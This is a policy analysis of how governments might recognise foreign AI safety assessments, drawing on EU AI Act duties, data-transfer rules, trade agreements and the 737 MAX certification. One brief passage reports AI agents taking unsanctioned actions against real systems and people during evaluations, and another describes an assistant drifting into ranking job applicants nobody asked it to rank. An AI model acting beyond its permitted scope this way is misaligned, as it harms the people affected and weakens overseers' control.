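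AI agents make this harder still. Schnurr considers an assistant that can plan, use other software and act across an organisation's systems. If asked to clear a full inbox, it might rank the job applications it finds there. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, but no person chose it. Article 25 makes a third party responsible when that party modifies the purpose, so it fits badly when the system's own behaviour changes the purpose. Schnurr asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the organisation using it. An authority that recognises an assessment of an agent could avoid some of this trouble by listing the software and data the agent may reach. A technician can check that list, and an agent without access to job applications can't rank them.

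Restricting the system's access would also help at the clinic. If the assistant had access only to the appointment calendar and passed any message that mentions symptoms to a nurse, it would be much less likely to start doing triage. The filter can be overcautious, since a false alarm only means that a nurse reads an extra message. The assessors in A could test the filter, and B could make its recognition depend on the clinic leaving it switched on.

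Where a product can't have such limits, supervisors who already visit the organisations using it are the most likely to notice a new use. They don't need access to the model or notice from the vendor. A health inspector can ask which AI tools the staff use, read a sample of recent conversations and see whether the assistant is deciding who gets treated first. Financial supervisors can ask banks similar questions. But some small clinics may go years between inspections, and an inspector who finds a problem may not be able to act against the vendor. If the AI Office supervises the system, the national authority must send the office a reasoned request, and the office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers.

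## What happens when a recognised system is passed on to others?

Most AI systems are passed on to other companies. A developer may license its model to a cloud company, a software firm may build a product on it, and a reseller may sell that product in a country the assessors never considered. Each party may know less about the assessment than the one before. Data protection law has the clearest rules on this problem.

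### Passing on personal data

Under the GDPR, protection must continue after data leaves the EU, including when the first foreign recipient sends it to somebody else. Otherwise, a company could send data to an approved country and have a partner there forward it to a country that the Commission would not approve.

According to the European Commission's decision on the United States, a company certified under the Data Privacy Framework may pass data on only for limited and specified purposes, and only under a contract that requires the recipient to protect the data as well as the framework does. These rules apply wherever the recipient is, and the same protection must continue if the recipient passes the data on again.

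Suppose a French hotel chain shares guest records with a certified American travel company. The travel company hires a contractor to send its emails and also gives the records to a car hire firm for that firm's own business. The travel company needs a contract with both. The contractor is an "agent" because it acts only on the travel company's instructions, so the travel company doesn't have to ask guests before using it. The car hire firm decides for itself how to use the records, so the travel company must tell guests about the disclosure and offer them the same choices as for a materially different use of their data.

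Each recipient must warn the travel company if it can no longer protect the data properly. Someone must then stop the processing or fix the problem.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework Principles* make the travel company liable if the email contractor misuses the records, unless the company proves that it was not responsible for the event that caused the damage. This clause covers only agents. If the car hire firm misuses the records, the travel company's main remedy is to enforce the contract.

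The car hire firm doesn't have to join the framework, but it must offer guests an equivalent way to complain. If the firm is in Mexico, American regulators may have little power over it. The Commerce Department can ask to see the privacy terms in a company's contracts with its agents, but the clause on independent recipients doesn't give the department that right. The framework therefore protects data least when the recipient is most free to decide how to use it.

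Liability is stricter when the American company is working on a European customer's instructions. According to the EDPB's *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework F.A.Q. for European businesses* (2026), the American company remains fully liable to that customer if a subcontractor fails to meet its data protection obligations. Before sending any data, the customer must check that the American company's certification is active and covers that data. A parent company's certification doesn't necessarily cover its subsidiaries.

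Under Japan's supplementary rules, a Japanese tour operator that receives a French customer's details for a booking must confirm and record the purpose for which it received them, and use them only for that purpose. If it gives the details to a hotel in Kyoto, the hotel must do the same. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2023) adds that a change in Japanese law now lets people ask to see a company's records of the data it has shared with or received from others. The French customer can therefore trace where the details went, and the hotel can't plausibly claim that it didn't know why the tour operator had them.

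The rules are stricter when the data leaves Japan. The company needs the person's informed consent unless Japan has found the destination country's data protection equivalent to its own, a binding arrangement guarantees equivalent protection, or one of a few legal exceptions applies. To get consent, the company must name the country and explain how that country's data protection differs from Japan's.

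### Why recognition usually stops after one step

Japan's rules for its own residents' data are looser. A Japanese company may send that data to a foreign company certified under the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR), a voluntary scheme that began among Pacific economies. Proteus Cyber's *Restrictions on onward transfers*, which reproduces part of the EU's decision on Japan, shows that the Commission did not allow EU data to be sent this way. The scheme creates no binding relationship between the sender and the recipient, and the Commission judged its protection clearly lower than Japan's.

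In December 2025 Japan also accepted the scheme's successor, Global CBPR, according to Baker McKenzie's *Personal Data Protection Commission* (2026). The European Commission's objection probably applies to the successor too. If so, a Japanese company could use the certification to send a Japanese customer's details to Singapore, but would need another legal basis to send a French customer's. The EU's recognition of Japan does not oblige it to recognise a scheme that Japan accepts.

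The EU lets Japanese companies send European data without consent to any country that Japan has found to have equivalent data protection, even if the EU has not assessed that country. This has had little effect so far because Japan has designated only the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The European Commission has to monitor onward transfers in case Japan designates a country with weak protection, and it could then suspend or narrow its decision on Japan.

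Product agreements are stricter. Suppose Switzerland agreed to accept certificates for gas boilers from a laboratory in Seoul. Under an ordinary MRA, the laboratory would test the boilers against Swiss rules, so its certificates would not show whether they met EU rules.

The updated EU–Swiss agreement removes that technical difficulty, because Swiss boiler rules will match the EU's, but the EU still wouldn't have to accept the Korean certificate. Under the protocol published by the Council of the European Union, each side accepts certificates only from bodies recognised under the agreement itself. Each side supervises the bodies under its own jurisdiction, and Swiss officials have no jurisdiction in South Korea. The agreement also applies only to the territory of the EU and Switzerland.

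Confidentiality rules are another obstacle. Officials may not disclose confidential information they obtain under the agreement or use it for another purpose, so if Switzerland passed on a Korean certificate, it might be unable to pass on the evidence behind it. A Swiss body could still use the Korean measurements as evidence and issue its own certificate, and the EU could then hold that body responsible if the work was poor.

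Some agreements also limit recognition by where the goods come from. Under these "rules of origin", a boiler made in Vietnam might not be covered by an agreement between two other countries, even if a recognised laboratory had tested it. The EU and Switzerland at first limited their MRA to goods originating in their own territories but later dropped this condition. The new protocol does not bring it back.

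An origin rule would make little sense for AI. A company might train a model in Texas, fine-tune it in Paris and run it on servers in Ireland, and none of these places determines how safe it is. A more useful rule would require that assessors can inspect the developer and obtain the model, wherever the developer is based.

Countries can avoid the problem by joining a single arrangement in which each member accepts all the others, as already happens in accreditation. The ten members of the international network of AI institutes would need 45 separate agreements, one for each pair, to recognise one another. A single arrangement would be simpler, but each member would depend on the weakest assessor in the group, so the members would need a way to suspend an assessor whose work had deteriorated.

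A shared arrangement can also have few users even when it has many members. Global CBPR had 13 participating countries and regions in January 2026, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, but only 118 certified companies. The Data Privacy Framework, which covers transfers to one country, has more than 30 times as many companies.

### From the developer to the end user

A general-purpose model can pass through several companies before anybody uses it. The EU AI Act gives each of them different information.

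| Who receives the model or system | How they might undermine the assessment | What the AI Act entitles them to |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Compressing the model or changing its filters | Nothing specific to hosts |
| Reseller | Selling it for untested uses or languages | Proof of conformity and instructions, if it is a high-risk system |
| Builder of an application | Adding data, tools and a new purpose | Documentation from the model's developer |
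| Organisation using the application | Using it in a way the builder did not expect | Instructions for use, if it is a high-risk system |
| Person dealing with it | Relying on it too much | Notice that they are dealing with AI, or that a listed high-risk system is helping to decide about them |

The most important duty for developers of general-purpose models is in Article 53, which requires them to give companies that want to build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model should perform, the kinds of system it can go into, the developer's acceptable use policy, the release date, the licence, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data.

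The list doesn't include test results. The developer must record the results of its evaluations in a separate file, which it gives to the AI Office or national authorities if they ask. A company in Warsaw that builds a recruitment assistant may therefore know how much text the model can read at once, but not how often the model gave unacceptable answers in Polish. The company could argue that it can't understand the model's limitations without that figure, but the Act also lets the developer protect its trade secrets. Many developers publish some results anyway, but usually not in enough detail for a foreign authority to judge whether the results apply to the assistant.

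The rules for high-risk systems are much better for this purpose. The provider must supply instructions stating the system's intended purpose, its accuracy in testing, and known circumstances that could make it dangerous. A hospital in Poland could compare these with its own patients and staff. But these duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and they will never cover an ordinary customer service assistant.

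A company that imports or distributes a high-risk recruitment tool has to check the paperwork before selling it. Freshfields notes that the roles of importer and distributor exist only for AI systems, not for general-purpose models. A reseller that sells access to a standalone model therefore doesn't have to check anything in either role.

Hosts are also easy to overlook. If a host compresses a model to save money, the application builder may receive documentation for one version and run another. If the builder's product is high-risk, the Act's requirement for written agreements with suppliers could cover the host. For other products, the builder would have to ask the host to promise in their contract not to alter the model.

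### Foreign systems whose results enter the EU

Sometimes the system stays abroad and only its output crosses the border. For example, a bank in Lyon might pay a company in Manila to score loan applications. The company uses AI software that nobody has sold in Europe and sends back the scores.

The AI Act covers this arrangement. It applies to foreign providers and deployers when the output of their systems "is used in the Union" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). The European Commission's *Recital 22* gives this kind of outsourcing as its example and says the aim is to prevent companies from circumventing the law.

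The recital refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", while the article doesn't mention intention. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) calls the difference slight but material. If the software's developer sold it only in the Philippines and didn't know that a customer was working for a French bank, the article's wording would still bring the developer under the Act, but the recital's might not. The article is binding, but a court could use the recital to interpret it more narrowly.

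An approval from a Philippine regulator would not replace the EU's requirements. The provider would have to assess the system against EU rules itself, since credit scoring is a listed use that doesn't require an outside certificate. A French supervisor would find it much easier to act against the bank than against a developer in Manila, so the bank has good reason to demand the assessment before signing the contract.

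The applicants' personal data also goes to Manila, and the transfer rules apply to it separately. The bank might use the European Commission's (2021) standard contract terms, which allow the recipient to use the data for a new purpose only with the person's consent, for legal claims, or to protect someone's vital interests. They also require people to be told about onward transfers the recipient intends to make. No comparable standard terms would stop the Manila company from replacing the scoring software with an unassessed version.

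Other countries' recognition rules could have the same gap. An authority that checks only the systems sold on its own market will miss a foreign service that sends back decisions about the country's residents.

### What an onward-transfer condition for AI could contain

None of these regimes has a ready-made clause for recognised AI assessments, but an authority could combine parts of them. The following terms are inferred from how the regimes work.

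- The recognition states the assessed version, its settings and safeguards, and the uses, users and languages it covers. Each company that passes the system on includes this statement.
- Each recipient accepts the conditions by contract and puts them in its own contracts, as under the Data Privacy Framework.
- Each recipient records who supplied the system and for which uses, as Japanese companies do with European data.
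- A recipient that wants to go beyond the conditions, or can no longer meet them, tells its supplier and the recognising authority first.
- The company that obtained the recognition remains liable for hosts and others that act on its instructions. Companies that build their own products answer for them.

A duty to notify the authority goes beyond the data rules, under which a recipient warns only the company that supplied the data. The duty seems worth adding because a supplier may not want to report a good customer. But if 5,000 companies each reported one change a month, the authority would receive 60,000 notices a year and read few of them. The duty should therefore cover only changes outside the stated conditions, and companies could keep records of other changes for inspectors.

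The authority also needs to decide what happens when recognition ends. A company that leaves the Data Privacy Framework may keep the data it has received if it continues to protect that data and confirms this every year. If the Commerce Department removes a company for persistently breaking the rules, the company must return or delete the data. An AI authority could similarly let a hospital keep using a system for a limited period after the supplier's recognition expired for administrative reasons, but require the hospital to stop at once if the assessors had found a dangerous fault.

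Contracts work best with a small number of identifiable companies. They are harder to enforce further from the original developer, because a developer in California has no contract with the fourth company in the chain and may not know it exists. If the authority keeps a public list that buyers can check, it can still refuse to treat that company's product as recognised.

### Open weights

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on their own computers, fine-tune it and give copies to others without telling the developer. The licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer usually doesn't know who is breaking it.

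The AI Act also exempts these developers from documenting a general-purpose model for companies that build on it, if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on its use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model, so a developer that attached many conditions on use might lose the exemption.

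One part of the onward-transfer condition, checking that the system is the version the assessors tested, works better for open weights than for a hosted service. Anyone can compute a file's checksum, a short code that changes if someone alters the file, and compare it with the checksum of the tested version. Customers of a hosted service usually have to take the company's word for which version they are using. Other institutes can also download the open weights and repeat the tests.

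The rest of the condition mostly fails. Nobody can make every later user accept a contract, record the purpose or report a change. The developer can't reasonably remain liable for people it has never dealt with. If the authority withdraws its recognition, the copies remain, because no official can order thousands of unknown users to delete them.

An authority should therefore rely only on findings that don't depend on users following any conditions. A high refusal rate is weak evidence, because a user can train the refusals away. It would be stronger evidence if skilled evaluators removed the safeguards, fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could, and still got no useful help with a biological weapon. That finding would apply to most people's copies, but it would become less reliable as fine-tuning methods and other tools improved. It should have an expiry date, even though the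 authority could not recall the model on that date.

The authority can attach the remaining conditions to an organisation that uses the model. A hospital that runs a downloaded model can commit to a particular checksum, a list of uses and regular inspections, and the recognition would cover only that hospital's system. A second hospital running the same file with the same settings could reuse many of the first hospital's test results, but would have to show that its staff and patients used the system in a similar way.

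## Should foreign assessments be recognised narrowly, broadly or not at all?

Conditions on versions, uses and resale make recognition safer, but each reduces the savings that make it attractive. Some writers therefore want governments to accept foreign assessments much more broadly, while others think governments should keep doing their own. Decades of trade agreements and two air disasters offer some evidence on both views.

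### The case for accepting a great deal

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports an argument that a developer can train a model once, sell it worldwide and change only the documentation for each market. If a British team has spent a month testing whether a model can help somebody make a virus, an Australian team that repeats the work on the same model with the same methods will mostly confirm that the British team did it competently.

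When several governments each run the same dangerous test, they also repeat its risks. In July 2026 UK AISI described AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing. The survey of middle powers reports that the institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

Without foreign assessments, many countries would have no independent assessment. A country of five million people can't easily hire a team to test frontier models, so if its health ministry refuses to rely on foreign tests, it has only the developer's claims to go on.

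*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2024) proposes that each country's AI safety institute evaluate models against international standards and that the institutes accept one another's results. Park would set different objectives for different tasks, such as safety for a system that acts autonomously and fairness for one that allocates jobs or loans. The institutes would therefore accept results on defined questions, which is narrower than recognising one another's assessments for all purposes.

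Other writers would certify countries instead of models. In *International governance of civilian AI* (2023, cited in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, 2024), Robert Trager and colleagues propose that an international organisation check whether each country's oversight of AI meets agreed standards. Other countries would refuse imports that depended on AI from those that failed. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) goes further and borrows from nuclear non-proliferation. It would bar countries from importing the most advanced chips unless an international agency had certified their frontier AI rules.

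Either plan would give governments a strong reason to build a proper regulator. But a certified country could still let a dangerous model through, just as an adequacy decision can't guarantee that a particular company protects its data. Both plans also need US cooperation. Anton Leicht, a critic discussed in the survey of middle powers, argues that international agreements can't bind a federal government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic imperative.

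*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues on more commercial grounds that certification would help companies enter foreign markets, let them pay for fewer duplicate assessments, and give regulators "political cover". That cover would also give officials less reason to examine the product.

### What recognition did for trade

Economists have measured the benefits of mutual recognition agreements for ordinary goods. *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation* (Cernat, 2022) collects studies in which the value of exports rose by 15–40% and the probability of exporting new products to new markets rose by up to 50%. *Your assessment is welcome here* (Blyde, 2023) found that Mexico's arrangement with the United States and Canada raised exports of covered electronics by about 23%.

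Small companies gain most from recognition because testing is largely a fixed cost. Cernat mentions a Greek maker of frozen yoghurt that spent €60,000 a year on a foreign certificate. The average small or medium-sized EU exporter sells less than €1 million abroad, so such a certificate would cost it at least 6% of its export sales. The average large exporter sells more than €25 million abroad and would spend less than 0.25%. A start-up selling a diagnostic program in six countries would gain far more from recognition than OpenAI would.

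Cernat's figures probably overstate the gains from the agreements, though. Correia de Brito and colleagues reviewed much of the same research and found the evidence on economic gains "not very powerful". Three of the nine qualitative studies in their review reported little or no effect, partly because governments had not carried out the agreements they signed. *How do mutual recognition agreements influence trade*, which covers 34 countries from 1995 to 2009, found that the effect varied with the type of agreement, the industry and the time since the agreement took effect.

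Repeated testing also accounts for only a small part of the cost of differing national rules. Correia de Brito and colleagues cite an estimate that non-tariff barriers added 21.5% to the cost of American goods exports to the EU, and they attribute no more than a few percentage points of that to duplicate testing. ECIPE's *Calling on the EU-US Trade and Technology Council* similarly projects that an agreement on machinery and electrical goods would cut trade costs by 2–6%. In telecoms equipment, estimated barriers stayed near 20% even though the EU and the United States had a working agreement. AI companies can expect similar results if governments accept one another's tests but keep different rules on documentation, incident reports and permitted uses.

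These studies count exports, so they can't show whether recognition made anybody safer or less safe.

### The agreement between the EU and the United States

The EU and the United States signed the most ambitious early recognition agreement in 1998, after four years of negotiation. A group of chief executives had pressed for it because they wanted companies to be able to test a product once and sell it on both sides of the Atlantic. The agreement had six annexes, each covering one sector.

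| Annex | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | In use from December 2000 | The industry already relied heavily on international standards |
| Electromagnetic interference | In use from December 2000 | The two sides had little trouble approving test bodies |
| Leisure boats | In use from June 2000 to 2006 | The EU added noise and emission rules that the annex did not cover |
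| Electrical safety | Never in use | The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, and the Commission fell out over test bodies |
| Medical devices | Defunct by 2003 | The two sides never finished the trial period |
| Factories that make medicines | Not in use by 2016, revived in 2017 | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not accepted European inspectorates as equivalent |

The three annexes that worked at first covered only about 20% of the trade that negotiators had expected the agreement to help.

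The dispute over electrical safety was about who would inspect the testing laboratories. OSHA received applications from fifteen member states, mostly in languages other than English. It insisted on visiting the laboratories itself and in October 2000 began asking for a fee. The annex required OSHA to rely on European authorities for those visits, so the Commission thought it had broken the agreement.

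The FDA had to judge the law and practice of every member state, and it wanted joint training and inspections before it accepted any of them. It also complained that it had too little money for the work. Canada evaluated all fifteen national systems in less time than the Americans had, so the task was possible. Correia de Brito and colleagues attribute much of the failure to mistrust and to agencies independent enough to ignore the spirit of what trade negotiators had signed.

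The annexes that came into use were also the ones companies needed least. The EU relaxed its rules to let makers of telecoms equipment declare their own products compliant, so American exporters had little use for a recognised laboratory. American boat builders kept using the European certifiers they already knew.

In 2004 a European Commission staff paper concluded that mutual recognition agreements were not worth pursuing unless the two sides had first aligned their rules. The EU and the United States signed one for marine equipment that year, and it went smoothly because both already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization.

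The US and EU eventually revived the medicines annex. FDA staff spent several years observing how European auditors examined national inspectorates, the two sides agreed a new text in 2017, and by July 2019, 21 years after the original signing, the FDA had recognised the inspectorates of all 28 countries then in the EU. The annex still covers only factory inspections, not approval of the medicines.

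Governments that want to recognise one another's AI assessments should probably begin with the staff who would have to rely on them. An agreement announced by ministers will do little if the regulator doubts the foreign institute and has no budget for visiting it. Experience with marine equipment also suggests that common rules have to come first, which is discouraging for AI because very few governments have said what a model must do to pass.

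### The case for keeping recognition narrow

Supporters of narrow recognition want the savings that recognition brings but doubt that the evidence can justify broader recognition. Lee and colleagues point out that adversarial tests and benchmark studies are not standardised, so outsiders struggle to verify or reproduce them. Regulators also ask for different levels of proof.

Even similar-looking rules can cover different models. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, while South Korea's threshold is 10^26 and the model must also meet two other tests. A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore has extra duties in the EU but none under the equivalent Korean rule. A Korean official could truthfully report that the model complies with Korean law even though nobody in Korea has had to examine its gravest risks.

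Treating two standards as equivalent can also weaken the stricter one. TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), by a coalition of American and European consumer groups, gives the example of one country that requires fabric to withstand 200°C and another that requires 180°C. If the two agree that anything within 10% is equivalent, fabric that burns at 180°C can enter the stricter country, and its 200°C limit no longer protects anyone from imports. For an AI model, a small gap in a headline figure can hide a larger difference in harm. A country that requires models to refuse 98% of dangerous requests might accept a foreign standard of 95% as close enough, which would allow five failures in every hundred such requests instead of two.

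TACD adds that equivalence discourages improvement, because a government that raises its own standard may disrupt the agreement. This may be the most serious objection to broad recognition for AI, since today's tests will probably look crude in a few years and governments will need to tighten them often.

### The case for withholding it

TACD also gives the clearest reasons for refusing recognition altogether in some fields. National regulators answer to their own citizens, who can request documents, comment on proposed rules and vote out the government. A foreign laboratory doesn't answer to those citizens and may work under weaker conflict-of-interest rules. Companies that can choose among assessors in several countries will look for the easiest one. Recognition also costs money to set up. TACD reported an estimate of more than $10 million on the American side for just one part of the 1998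 agreement.

For frontier AI, the conflict of interest may lie with the foreign government itself. The most capable models come mostly from the United States and China, whose governments want their own companies to outcompete foreign rivals. A bad finding could reduce those companies' foreign sales. An assessor in a country without such a company has less to gain from a favourable result, but it needs the developer's permission to test the model.

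Separate assessments also catch mistakes. Suppose each assessor has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If every country relies on the same assessor, there is a 20% chance that the flaw reaches all of them. Three independent assessors would all miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). The advantage shrinks if they use the same methods, because they will tend to miss the same things. Common methods make foreign results easier to accept, but they also make a second assessment less useful.

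The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known example of what can go wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017, after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Aviation authorities elsewhere relied largely on the FAA's findings when they accepted it. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down repeatedly because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. MCAS contributed to two crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

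A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities examined the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX and reported in October 2019 that the documents Boeing had sent to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Foreign authorities that relied on the FAA had therefore relied on a file that lacked the most important evaluation. A second authority provides a much weaker check by reading the same file than by testing the product.

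Afterwards the foreign authorities did more of the work themselves. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, the EU's aviation agency, EASA, followed a day later, and the FAA acted a day after that. EASA then carried out its own review and test flights, and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. It agreed with most of the FAA's solution but added conditions. For example, it let pilots switch off a false stall warning that might distract them, and temporarily barred autopilot for certain high-precision landings.

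The case supports keeping a power to suspend more clearly than it supports refusing recognition. European regulators could ground the aircraft without waiting for Washington because they had never given up that right. Their independent review improved the result, but it took a large agency with decades of experience nearly two years, and few AI regulators could do anything comparable. Two crashes also do not show how often reliance fails, since authorities have relied on one another's work for many other aircraft without a similar disaster. The danger may be harder to spot with AI. Crashes are public and investigators can usually establish their cause, but a lending model that wrongly rejects thousands of people may leave no obvious trace.

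### How many countries could take part?

Recognition depends on a country having requirements to check against, somebody to do the checking and an authority that can act on the result. In the survey of twenty middle-power jurisdictions, including the EU, Japan, Brazil and Kenya, few had all three.

| What recognition needs | What the survey found, as of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Some provision for evaluating or verifying AI | 16 of 20 jurisdictions, with 136 provisions between them |
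| Legal force | 6 of the 136 provisions |
| A binding duty on the developer of a model | 2 provisions, one in the EU and one in South Korea |
| Independent checking | 30 provisions allow a third party, while 90 provide for self-assessment |
| A public body that evaluates AI | 11 of 20 jurisdictions |
| A body of that kind with power to act on its findings | 1, the EU's AI Office |

The table weakens the argument about duplicated testing, at least for now. A mutual recognition agreement removes a second test that the law would otherwise require, but most of these jurisdictions don't legally require any testing. Recognition would save effort mainly for government institutes and for companies that test voluntarily.

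Some countries would also have no assessments to send one another. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on assessing systemic risk require anyone to give the result to a named authority. If a Chilean company assessed its model under one of the others, a Norwegian regulator might find that no Chilean authority had a copy.

The survey covers only published civilian rules, so it may miss work by defence and intelligence agencies. Its jurisdictions all have some weight in AI governance, so smaller countries are probably less prepared. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different sample of 24 countries. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification, and fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Without such arrangements, a country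 may not notice when a system with a foreign approval starts to fail.

One-sided reliance requires much less of a country, and existing authorities could begin with it. Japan's guideline for government purchases of generative AI requires suppliers to complete check sheets, with a verification step before release and another after a major model update. An official could accept a British or Singaporean test as evidence for one item on the check sheet. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates already expects qualified outsiders to review the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers every year, and a foreign review might meet that expectation. Neither country would need a new treaty or an institute that can test frontier models.

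### Is narrow recognition worth having for general-purpose models?

A company that sells a general-purpose model may object that narrow recognition is worthless to it. If an authority recognises an assessment only for the uses that the assessors examined, the recognition will cover a handful of tasks, and customers will soon use the model for hundreds more. This objection holds for limits based on use, but an authority can limit recognition in other ways.

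An authority could recognise foreign assessments by type of risk. It could accept a foreign finding about biological weapons or hacking for all uses of a model and leave hiring, lending and medical triage to its own regulators. Broad recognition makes sense for dangerous capabilities because they can reach every system built on the model. This approach would keep most of the benefit of recognition, because the foreign tests it relied on would be the ones that need the scarcest experts. The authority would still have to check which versions of the model the finding covers, and it might never see the most sensitive evidence behind it.

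The authority could also accept the test results without accepting the conclusion. TACD finds recognition least objectionable when it covers only checks against the importing country's own standards and that country's regulators remain responsible for safety. Industry has proposed something similar for cybersecurity, where the EU and the United States committed in August 2025 to negotiate a mutual recognition agreement. *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026), by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, suggests starting with competent assessment bodies and agreed test results. Consumer groups and technology companies rarely want the same thing from a trade agreement, so their similar positions here make this a promising place to begin.

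An authority can accept a foreign institute's test results without accepting its conclusions only if it has its own standard for judging those results, and few governments have set one. A regulator without a standard might learn that a model completed 30% of a set of simulated cyberattacks and have no way to decide whether that was too many. If it also adopted the foreign institute's limit, it would in practice be accepting the foreign conclusion.

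A fixed period would force a decision about agreements that are no longer useful. The EU and the United States left the annexes on electrical safety and medicines unused for years without ever formally suspending or ending them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* pairs mutual recognition with periodic reviews of safety standards, which would also reduce the danger that recognition locks in an old test.

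An expiry date does not protect against a fault that appears early. The first 737 MAX crash came about 19 months after the FAA certified the aircraft, so a two-year approval would still have been valid. An authority that recognises an AI assessment for a year also needs the power to stop relying on it the same day it learns of a fault, and someone has to report faults to it.
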